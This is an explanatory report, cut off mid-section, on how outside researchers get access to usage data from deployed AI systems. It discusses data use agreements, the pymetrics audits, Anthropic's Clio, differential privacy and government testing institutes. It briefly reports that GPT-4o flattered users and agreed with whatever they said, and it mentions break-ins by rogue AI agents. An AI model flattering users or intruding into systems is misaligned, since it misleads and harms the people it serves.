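# Research partnerships with AI companies and legal rights of access to deployed AI systems

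## What deployment research is and who holds the data

Deployment research studies AI systems as people and organisations use them, and the effects of that use. It differs from pre-release testing, in which developers grade a model's answers to prepared questions. It uses deployment data (also called telemetry), which are the records a company keeps of a system in use, such as what users typed, how the system responded and how long people stayed. Companies hold nearly all of this data. An outside researcher who wants it must either reach a voluntary agreement with the company (a research partnership) or rely on a legal entitlement that the company cannot refuse at will (an access right).

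### A question that tests before release cannot answer

Before release, testers can check how a chatbot replies to a message from a lonely person, but test prompts can't show whether it makes heavy users lonelier, because loneliness changes over weeks and there is no real user behind a test prompt. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment on such effects, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They note that effects can vary considerably with a user's personality and with how much human company the user already has. If so, studying the model alone could not show whether it makes its users lonelier.

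It is also hard to tell whether heavy users are lonely because of the chatbot or started using it because they were lonely. Random assignment can show the effects of whatever experimenters assign, but they can hardly assign someone to become a heavy user, and the question is about people who become heavy users by choice. Following those people over months requires the company's usage records, linked to survey answers that the company does not normally have.

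In spring 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it now flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI admitted in a post-mortem, quoted in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on some of its users, had come out well. Developers can test for sycophancy before release, so this episode supports a weaker point than the loneliness case does, namely that developers overlook problems that become apparent in use.

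Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) give more general reasons in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. A product on the market is usually a chain of models, data sources and other software, so a benchmark score for one model covers only part of it. Users also adapt to the system's output and find uses that nobody planned for. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring after release and sorted the work into six categories, ranging from whether a system still functions as intended to its large-scale effects on society. Vadlamani and colleagues see no good benchmarks for one of these categories, the interaction between people and AI.

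### The records and who keeps them

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, name most of the records in this table.

| Record | What a researcher can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people ask for, and how the system answers in ordinary use | What the person did with the answer |
| System traces: retrieved documents, plugin calls, errors | Which component caused a failure | Whether the user noticed |
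| Safety-filter triggers | How often, and on what subjects, the company's safeguards acted | Harmful exchanges that the filter missed |
| Engagement figures | How often and how long people use the product | Why they come back |
| Incident reports and user feedback | Failures bad enough for someone to report | How common they are |
| Version records | Which model and settings were live on a given day | Anything about users |
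| Internal evaluation results | What the company already knew | Problems it never looked for |

Most questions need several of these. For the loneliness question, researchers would need engagement figures to identify heavy users, prompts to see what those users talk about, and version records to rule out a new model as the cause of any change in their behaviour.

The developer of a model does not hold all of this either. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, describes how the information is split along the supply chain. The developer or its cloud host knows which businesses build on the model, the business that runs an application knows how people use it, and any harm falls on people who may not know that an AI system was involved. If a hospital software firm buys access to a model through an API (a channel for other programs rather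 than for people), it sees how the model is used, while the developer may only be able to guess the purpose of the exchanges. Strauss and colleagues noted a similar gap at Anthropic, where Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without exposing individuals, covered users of the company's own app but not business customers on the API. An agreement with the developer alone may therefore miss the uses that matter most in medicine or finance.

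### Levels of access

The easiest way to study a deployed AI system is to send prompts to the public product and examine the replies, which can answer many research questions. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledges that inputs and outputs may be enough to examine whether an application discriminates unlawfully. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics and nonprofits evaluate bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But researchers see only the replies to their own prompts, so they can establish that a chatbot will encourage self-harm when prompted in a certain way, but not how often it does so with real users.

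"How often" is a question for usage records, the second level.

Access to model internals serves different purposes again. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide access to a model into five forms:

- sampling, which means collecting outputs automatically, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word;
- fine-tuning, or training the model further on material of the researcher's choice;
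- inspecting the parameters and the computations that turn an input into an output;
- modifying those internals to see what changes;
- background information ("meta" access), such as the training data or related models of different sizes.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers. They concluded that sampling is enough for many current evaluations, but that interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often requires both inspecting and modifying the model. Some interviewees had dropped projects because they lacked access. Bucknall and Trager want a special API for researchers that offers version stability, among other features, because researchers lose the model they are studying if the company replaces it halfway through.

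None of the five forms includes usage records. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every parameter without learning anything about the people who talk to it. So the levels do not form a single ranking in which access to internals includes access to usage records.

The last level is access to internal documents and staff, which can fill gaps in the data, such as what a filter was meant to catch, which users were part of an experiment, and what the company had seen before release. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, can ask staff about these things directly. One commenter suggested NTIA look at the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city. Deeper access brings greater risks to trade secrets, security and user privacy, so NTIA wants researchers vetted first.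 According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers typically query the product, trusted auditors get partial access under controlled conditions, and regulators get at least as much access as auditors. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but even they don't see all of a system's behaviour and risks.

### How much published research looks at deployment

Strauss and colleagues tried to count deployment research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They first removed about half by keeping only papers whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust". They then used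 an OpenAI language model to filter out papers that weren't about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and they used the model to assign each to one of eight categories. The corporate papers were concentrated in two categories, alignment and testing.

The headline percentages come from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, safety-related or not. It covered eight areas: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, behavioural effects, disclosure and copyright. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%) touched on any of these areas. Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural effects such as persuasion and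 sycophancy, and none dealt with addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. It therefore does not support the announcement by the AI Disclosures Project, the authors' research group, that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs address only pre-release concerns. The paper's table also lists a safety percentage for each area. If that is the share of the area's papers that count as safety work, then about 114 of the 693 safety papers (author-adjusted, companies and universities combined), or about 16%, fall in the eight areas.

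The keywords are also imprecise. The medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search can miss a paper about patients and diagnoses. The behavioural terms include "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "loneliness" or "companionship". The search also picks up papers that don't study real use, such as a laboratory benchmark of financial questions, which matches "financial" but involves no customers. These errors arise because the search counts topics, which are a poor guide to whether a study used data from real use. When the authors used two AI models to examine the testing and evaluation papers more closely, only around 15 to 35% dealt substantively with issues after deployment.

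With this much noise, the difference between 4% and 6% is not very reliable, but the finding that behavioural research is scarce probably is. Even if the search missed two papers for every one it found, the total would still be 66 out of about 5,100.

The companies' own researchers publish little about deployment, although they have the logs. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to a preoccupation with existential risk and partly to commercial incentives. Detailed logs can document bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and a company that releases them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Strauss and colleagues therefore argue that purpose-built access for outsiders probably requires safe harbours from liability, and that otherwise deployment research "will have to rely on public-private partnerships", meaning companies working with independent researchers, sometimes with public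 bodies involved. They favour a tiered system of disclosure and treat partnerships as a fallback. They are unenthusiastic about existing partnerships, in which academics typically get highly constrained access and need the company's approval to publish.

### Working from public material

Researchers with neither a company agreement nor a legal right of access can still use public collections of conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) considers WildChat likely the best of these. WildChat's makers offered free chatbots running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed that the conversations might be published. The first release contains more than a million conversations, about half of them in English. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and covers 25 models. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations come from a demonstration site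 for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots.

Such collections are useful for research. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) draws on WildChat to study how people's ways of addressing a chatbot take shape, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses it to describe chatbot use in one country. But WildChat's conversations are far from a random sample, which at a million conversations would be large enough even for a product with more than 700 million weekly users. A free service without a login may attract people in countries that ban ChatGPT, or people who want to write explicit material away from their own accounts, and nobody knows the users' ages or incomes. Power users are also more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

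*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used both the Copilot logs, which cannot be released, and the 4.8 million conversations in a later edition of WildChat. In WildChat, the researchers could link one person's conversations only by a scrambled IP address and a location, so they treat their results about individual users with caution. They also found huge spikes of machine-like traffic, with identical templates for translation and similar tasks, and discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. A study of heavy users and loneliness could not rely on WildChat, because researchers would lose track of the subjects and have no way to ask them how they felt.

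Incident databases collect reports of harm after the fact. They can show that a harm happened but not how often, because reporting is voluntary, much of it starts with the press, and the databases don't count the uses in which nothing went wrong.

Companies could fill part of the gap by publishing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of public disclosure. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the items were new and several others had become stricter. The scores for individual topics are more informative, with companies earning 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact. None gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. On usage data, Anthropic scored three points out of five, OpenAI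 one and Google none. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said that they lack information from their customers about how the models are used.

Five of the 13 companies disclosed that they give outside researchers API credits (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer), and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they grant specialised access and to how many users. The index measures disclosure, so a company scores nothing for university partnerships it doesn't disclose.

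OpenAI now publishes Signals, a regularly updated set of aggregate figures on ChatGPT use that is open to anyone. The nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 providers, and its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found more public information on usage and possible labour-market effects than ever before. The frequency of harms and serious incidents is still unknown.

### Access by agreement and access by right

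When a company publishes data voluntarily, it chooses which figures to release. A research partnership can give an outsider other figures, or the records behind them, if the company agrees. The company picks the partner, and the contract sets which data the partner sees, for how long, and how much say the company has over publication. With a legal right of access, the law sets who qualifies and for what purpose, and an authority or a court can overrule a refusal. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives such a right to researchers who study very large online platforms and search engines. EU data protection law also gives individual users a right of access to their own data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to request their ChatGPT histories, which they then donated.

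A company can decline a research partnership because it dislikes the question, without giving that reason, but it must give grounds for refusing a legal request. However, a legal right covers only what its wording specifies. A right to existing records does not by itself require a company to run an experiment on its live product, lend an engineer to explain the logs or keep an old model running until a study ends. Researchers need the company's cooperation for those things.

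## What a research agreement contains

The contract behind a research partnership is usually called a data use agreement, and outsiders can seldom read it. Two contracts with pymetrics, an American company that screened job applicants for large employers, are exceptions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) includes the agreement that gave the researchers records of about four million applications. Northeastern University signed the earlier contract in 2020 for an audit of the company's software, and the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, put it online.

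On the pymetrics site, applicants played short games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random profiles in its database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not. This system is much simpler than a chatbot, but a researcher who wants a chatbot company's logs has to settle the same points.

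### Parties, purpose and data

The university and pymetrics are the parties to the later agreement. The lead researcher signs only to acknowledge the terms and promise reasonable efforts to keep them. A company has good reason to prefer contracting with an institution, which can pay if something goes wrong. Here the university is responsible for the researcher's breaches and must cover pymetrics' losses from claims over the university's use of the data. The clause also protects the company's "trustees" and "students", so someone presumably copied it from a university's template and swapped the parties. A researcher without an institution could hardly accept such a clause.

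The researchers may use the data only for the research programme described in an exhibit to the agreement, and any other use needs written consent. A company wants this purpose defined narrowly so that its data isn't used in a study it never agreed to, while researchers want room to follow what they find. The exhibit centres on whether pymetrics' algorithms rate the same people low everywhere, but it also includes the question of how they perform across demographic groups and allows "various group-level analyses". Without that wording, the researchers would have needed further consent for the analysis behind the paper's most damaging finding, which is about race.

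It is in the company's interest to send as few data fields as possible. The agreement lists anonymised applicant IDs, model scores, occupation codes and demographic answers. The IDs were crucial because they let the researchers follow an applicant from employer to employer. The list begins with "including", and the researchers also received data it doesn't mention, such as gameplay features and the names of employers. Pymetrics supplied everything "as is". It promised that it had the authority to share the data, but not that the data was complete or correct, and an outsider has little way to check.

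Security terms cause less conflict, since neither side wants a leak. The researchers had to encrypt the data, log who used it, and restrict it to team members who needed it. They could not share it with anyone else without consent or try to identify applicants. The ban on sharing protects applicants as well as trade secrets, but it means other researchers can't rerun the analysis unless pymetrics agrees.

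Neither party pays the other under this agreement. In return for the data, the university must give pymetrics its results and periodic progress reports. The company also gets a free licence to use the project's inventions in its internal research, and it owns any improvements to its own technology, whoever makes them.

### Publication review and confidential information

Under the pymetrics agreement, the lead researcher "will be free to publish" on certain conditions. The main one is that pymetrics sees each manuscript 30 days in advance and can require the researchers to delete its confidential information. To do so, it has to identify a passage and show that it meets the definition of confidential information. By contrast, the approval clauses that Strauss and colleagues found to be typical let a company block a paper without giving a reason.

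The definition of confidential information therefore matters as much as the review. This agreement covers only information that a party provided in writing and clearly marked as confidential, unless it was public, the recipient already had it, or the recipient worked it out independently. A company would prefer a definition that covers anything it discloses. Even under the narrower definition, pymetrics could have marked the whole dataset confidential and then objected to every figure the researchers computed from it. To prevent this, the agreement requires the company to let the researchers disclose enough about the data for "complete and accurate publication" of their results, regardless of its other terms. Researchers negotiating a similar agreement should probably ask for this provision first.

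Bommasani and colleagues summarise the publication terms as a 30-day review and removal of confidential information only. The printed text contains two more conditions. If a manuscript discloses something patentable that relates directly to the data, pymetrics can delay publication for up to another 30 days. If the findings are negative, pymetrics can start fixing the problem at once and have its efforts documented in the researchers' paper. This second condition doesn't let the company suppress a result. It resembles practice in computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it.

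American universities have a legal reason to resist approval clauses. US export rules exempt "fundamental research" from licensing if the researchers are free to publish, and a short review for patents or a sponsor's proprietary information does not remove the exemption. Northeastern University (2026) states in its standard contract for company-sponsored work that the purpose is "fundamental scientific research". A university team can therefore tell a company that the university can't easily accept an approval clause.

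### How access ends

The researchers had the data until 31 December 2025 and had to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term. Either side could also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, on 30 days' notice. The publication clause survives termination, so pymetrics could not have stopped a paper by cancelling. But the notice period is as long as the review period, so a company that disliked a draft could cancel on the day it arrived, and the researchers would no longer have the data by the time peer reviewers asked for another analysis.

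An agreement can have this effect even when it ends amicably. The paper was received on 13 January 2026, about two weeks after access ended. Unless the parties had extended the term, the researchers could not have returned to the data to answer reviewers or later critics. Researchers would be better off with an agreement that lasts beyond peer review and that the company can cancel only for a breach.

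### What the agreement made possible

The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first to observe a single vendor's hiring algorithms in use across many employers.

Bommasani and colleagues first looked for adverse impact, the term in US employment law for a selection process that disadvantages a group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The researchers counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was also statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Pymetrics passes when all positions are pooled. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the company's own researchers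 had published a similar result. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and pooling can hide opposite biases in different jobs. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The positions that disadvantaged Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants.

For Black applicants, these percentages cover fewer than half of the positions (772 of 1,746), because only 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers dropped positions with too few answers. The researchers expect the true number of affected applicants to be higher.

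The other main finding is that the algorithms reject more people from every position they apply to than independent decisions would. Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were independent and went against the applicant at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. The observed figures also exceed the paper's more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

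It is less clear that reliance on one vendor caused the repeated rejections. Any consistent assessment will reject some people repeatedly, including one that correctly identifies who would do the job badly, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment in which experimenters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections across employers looked independent. But those CVs were designed to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality could hardly have produced repeated rejections. The adverse-impact finding does not have this problem because it doesn't require a measure of quality.

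To find out whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. They received results for 939 applicants, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied more widely than they actually had but not everywhere, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. The printed agreement did not require pymetrics to run its models for the researchers, so this part of the study depended on the company's goodwill.

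### The 2020 audit and its critics

The audit contract had a different purpose. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues wanted to check whether pymetrics' code tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release. Their 2021 paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, calls this a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a willing company's system with privileged access. The two contracts share much of their wording but differ on some important terms.

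| Term | Audit contract (2020) | Agreement behind the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $104,465 to the university | None |
| Permitted use | Checking the method of building models; no follow-up project | Outcomes across employers and demographic groups |
| Confidential material | Includes data, source code and know-how, marked or not | Written information marked as confidential |
| Editing by the company | Expressly forbidden | No express ban |
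| Notice to terminate | 90 days | 30 days |
| Later employment | Lead auditor signs a non-compete | No such clause |

The older contract, with Wilson's team, offers stronger protection against editing because it explicitly rules out edits by the company. Bommasani and colleagues write that their agreement leaves pymetrics unable to edit or veto the research. That is a fair reading, but it has to be inferred from the agreement's limits on deletion.

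As a precaution, Wilson's team had pymetrics pay their university rather than the auditors personally, and Wilson and colleagues report that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. They had considered working for free but thought this would set a bad precedent, because few academics or journalists could then afford to do audits. They also kept their tests secret from pymetrics. Wilson published the contract, the non-compete, the budget and the final report in *Algorithm Audits*, blacking out one section of the report because it described how pymetrics trains its models.

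The auditors received the working files for seven completed models, one of them with its full data. They posed as a dishonest employer and fed in manipulated data about current staff, but could not get a biased model past the test. But they found that a data scientist could upload an untested model, because no software check prevented it. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

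The researchers had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or to examine combinations of race and gender. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or the checks that pymetrics ran on real applicants once a model was live.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) used the audit as its main example of research with a conflict of interest. The company, pymetrics, had paid for the audit and defined its scope, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. Young and colleagues credit the auditors with being open about all this but deny that disclosure is enough. They doubt that the audit paper would have appeared if the results had gone against pymetrics. The contract gave the auditors the right to publish bad results, so the company could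 not simply have suppressed them, but the auditors could still have decided not to write them up.

The criticism of the audit's scope has held up best. The audit examined a test that pymetrics ran before release, on a reference group of earlier players. Wilson and colleagues warned that this group might not resemble the people who would apply, but they were somewhat reassured by the company's statement that it retested live models and replaced any that failed. The later study looked at the real applicants and found adverse impact at dozens of positions, so the retests must have missed these or come after many people had applied. It also examined race and gender together, and found that almost 44% of the applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

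Both results can be correct, because a model can pass before release and fail in use. Pymetrics's marketing said it had been "independently audited", and clients who read this were unlikely to make that distinction.

Still, the audit was much better than the one another hiring company, HireVue, bought from the consultancy ORCAA for one of its assessments at about the same time. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA examined documents and talked to staff and outside stakeholders but did not analyse HireVue's data or models itself. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release and put the audit behind a nondisclosure agreement. Brookings suggests that auditors should control publication except for narrow exceptions agreed in advance, be paid before they deliver results, and have no other financial ties to the company. Wilson's contract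 comes close to this. However, the terms don't cover who chooses the question, which was the weak point of the pymetrics audit.

### Nonprofits, application programmes and government institutes

A nonprofit can sign much the same contract as a university, but it may lack an ethics board, a legal office and the funds to cover an indemnity. The "fundamental research" argument also helps it less if publishing isn't its main business. Its position therefore depends on what it can negotiate. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works inside the company on terms that let Anthropic require narrow redactions but not veto a report.

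Some companies run programmes that any researcher can apply to. The company selects among the applicants and gives them all the same terms, so there is little to negotiate. These programmes usually seem to offer API credits, and several developers disclosed in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that they provide them. Credits pay only for the researcher's own prompts, so the company has few secrets to protect and little reason to review the paper. The terms are therefore the least restrictive available, but researchers studying deployment also get the least useful data.

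Government institutes have a different kind of agreement, mainly about dangerous capabilities. The US centre for AI testing, part of the Commerce Department, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These provide for tests before release and "targeted research", and CIO Dive reports that the centre will also assess models after deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute has also used voluntary agreements. Microsoft announced one with the United Kingdom alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

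An institute can bring security clearances and classified knowledge that no university has, but it answers to a government whose priorities change. The centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, links the framework to recent break-ins by rogue AI agents. A month after completing it, the White House still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

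By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The companies may still be learning from the centre's tests, but outside researchers now learn little from them.

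### Why companies agree

A company that signs takes on legal work and a risk of bad publicity, usually without any legal duty to do so. The pymetrics contracts give some idea of what it gets in return. The 2020 contract allowed pymetrics to name the university in a press release, and both contracts allowed it to ask for results in a form suited to its current and prospective clients. Brookings points out that every vendor of hiring software claims to have unbiased models, so clients have trouble telling them apart, which makes an outside researcher's verdict useful to a vendor. But a weak audit may be nearly as useful for this purpose as a thorough one. HireVue publicised its audit even though, as The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports, critics widely dismissed it as a PR stunt.

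Companies also want expertise. Brookings suggests that audits can help smaller vendors that have no specialists of their own. Pymetrics, for example, got early notice of anything it needed to fix under the clause on negative findings. Large companies give similar reasons. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that the government tests "help us understand whether our systems are working as intended", and also spoke of building trust.

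Young and colleagues suspect that companies also want to head off regulation. They argue that companies use ethics research to make binding rules look unnecessary, and report that pymetrics drew on the audit paper in its lobbying. The lobbying shows that the paper was useful to the company afterwards, but it is weaker evidence of why pymetrics signed in 2020. Nobody knew then how the audit would turn out, although its narrow scope made a bad result less likely.

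These motives give a company little reason to welcome a study like the one from 2026. Pymetrics had less reputation to lose by the time the study appeared, because another company had bought it in August 2022. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data or even collecting demographic information, and they recommend that legislators consider making researcher access compulsory.

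## How usage data reach outside researchers

Pymetrics gave its researchers individual records, with an ID in place of each applicant's name. That is harder to do with chatbot conversations. People tell a chatbot about their illnesses, their boss and their marriage, and someone who knows them could recognise them from the text alone. A company that has agreed to a study therefore still has to decide how much of the original record the researcher will see. It can:

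- hand over records without names, or open them in a secure environment;
- have its own AI models label the conversations, and release only totals;
- add random noise to statistics before releasing them;
- keep the records and run the researcher's questions or code itself.

Companies can also combine these routes. Each route leaves something different that the researcher cannot check.

### Records without names

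A company de-identifies records by deleting names, email addresses and account numbers and giving every user a random ID. A study of loneliness among heavy users needs these IDs because researchers can't tell from totals whether the same people became lonelier.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that specialists consider deleting names alone insufficient protection for releasing sensitive data to the public. Companies therefore tend to control where researchers work as well. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a range of arrangements for social media data, in which companies can release harmless data freely. For more sensitive data, researchers may have to use a secure server or an encrypted laptop that the company supplies. For the most sensitive data, they may have to work in a real or virtual company facility under continual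 monitoring. King and Persily see a side benefit in fully auditing researchers' work, since a complete log makes the analysis easier for others to repeat.

Researchers working inside such an environment can look for contradictions in the data, such as a day with no traffic or a user who sends messages before signing up. They can't see what the company left out before giving them access, so they may not notice if a type of user is missing.

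### Totals from the company's own models

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented example of a system that releases only totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes short answers to set questions, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details. Simple features, such as the number of turns, need no model.
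2. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts neighbouring answers into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
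6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to specific tasks.

An analyst can then see that web and mobile app development accounts for more than 10% of a million conversations without reading any of them. Processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good evidence that Clio can count topics, but weaker evidence that it can count the things deployment researchers most want to count. The test chats were generated from a neat list of categories, and it is probably easier to tell coding from travel planning than to tell whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot. Outsiders who receive only the clusters can't read the conversations in them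 to check whether the labels fit. They could try the method on WildChat, as Tamkin and colleagues did for a demonstration, but this would not show how well it had worked on Anthropic's users.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to the text it produces. Tamkin and colleagues tested the protection instead and found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's output.

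For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This is reasonable, since the company can't ban an account it can't identify. But it also lets insiders search for small and unusual patterns that the standard output would hide from an outside partner.

### Statistics with added noise

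Differential privacy does come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a company wants to publish a count. Let $D$ be its records and $D'$ the same records with one person added or removed. A procedure $M$ for producing the published figure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

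Including one person's data can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be without that person, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.105, so the published figure reveals very little about whether a particular person is in the data.

The standard way to achieve this for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most that one person can change the count, divided by $\varepsilon$. If each person counts once and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the scale is 10, and the noise changes the count by no more than about 30 in 95% of cases ($10 \times \ln 20 \approx 30$).

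Suppose that in one month 50 users tell a chatbot that they intend to harm themselves and 50,000 ask it for recipes. The published self-harm figure will usually be between 20 and 80, an error of up to 60%, and the recipe figure between 49,970 and 50,030, an error of up to 0.06%. If both rose by a fifth the next month, researchers could detect the 10,000 extra recipe users but not the 10 extra self-harm users. The noise is equally large in both cases because it has to hide one person, however many others there are. Breaking the figures down increases the relative error. Split across ten age bands, the 50 users come to about five per band, each with its own noise of up to 30.

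The noise described above protects privacy only if each person can change the count by at most one. If the company counts conversations, and one user can have 200 of them, the noise must be 200 times as large to give the same protection. The usual remedy is to cap the number of conversations counted per person, but this discards much of the data that a study of heavy use needs.

Each additional statistic about the same people also reduces their privacy. Ten statistics released at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each can add up to a total of 1, which is why specialists call $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget. To stay within the budget, a company has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

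Researchers who know $\varepsilon$ can allow for the noise in their analysis, but they can't check the count to which the noise was added. If the company's classifier missed half of the self-harm messages, the published figure would be far too low, and statistical correction would not reveal the error. Zaccour and colleagues want companies to tell auditors at least the sample size and the privacy budget.

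### Minimum group sizes

A cruder protection is to publish nothing about groups below a certain size. With a minimum of 100, the statistics would include an exact count of the 50,000 recipe users but omit the 50 users at risk of self-harm. Adding noise instead would give an approximate figure for the smaller group.

A system like Clio can omit a harm even when enough conversations show it to meet the minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. If 90 conversations show the same harm but the software splits them into two clusters of 45, it removes both. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. Clusters must also include a minimum number of accounts, so one user's 500 alarming conversations would not appear either. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential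 behaviour.

A larger sample can reveal rarer harms. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 25,000 turns up about 40 times in a million conversations, which is below the minimum, and about 400 times in ten million, which is well above it (provided that the software doesn't also create ten times as many clusters). At Clio's cost per conversation, the larger run would cost about $4,900. The company normally chooses the sample size, but researchers would do well to negotiate it, because it can determine whether outsiders ever see a harm.

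### Social Science One

The most instructive attempt to give outside researchers company data involved Facebook. The project added noise to the data, set a minimum size, and had an independent body oversee the company, but it still went wrong in ways that took years to discover.

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, developed the plan in 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. They started from the problem that companies won't give the same person both full access and the freedom to publish. Employees and consultants with access need approval to publish, and outside academics, who can publish what they like, see little of the data.

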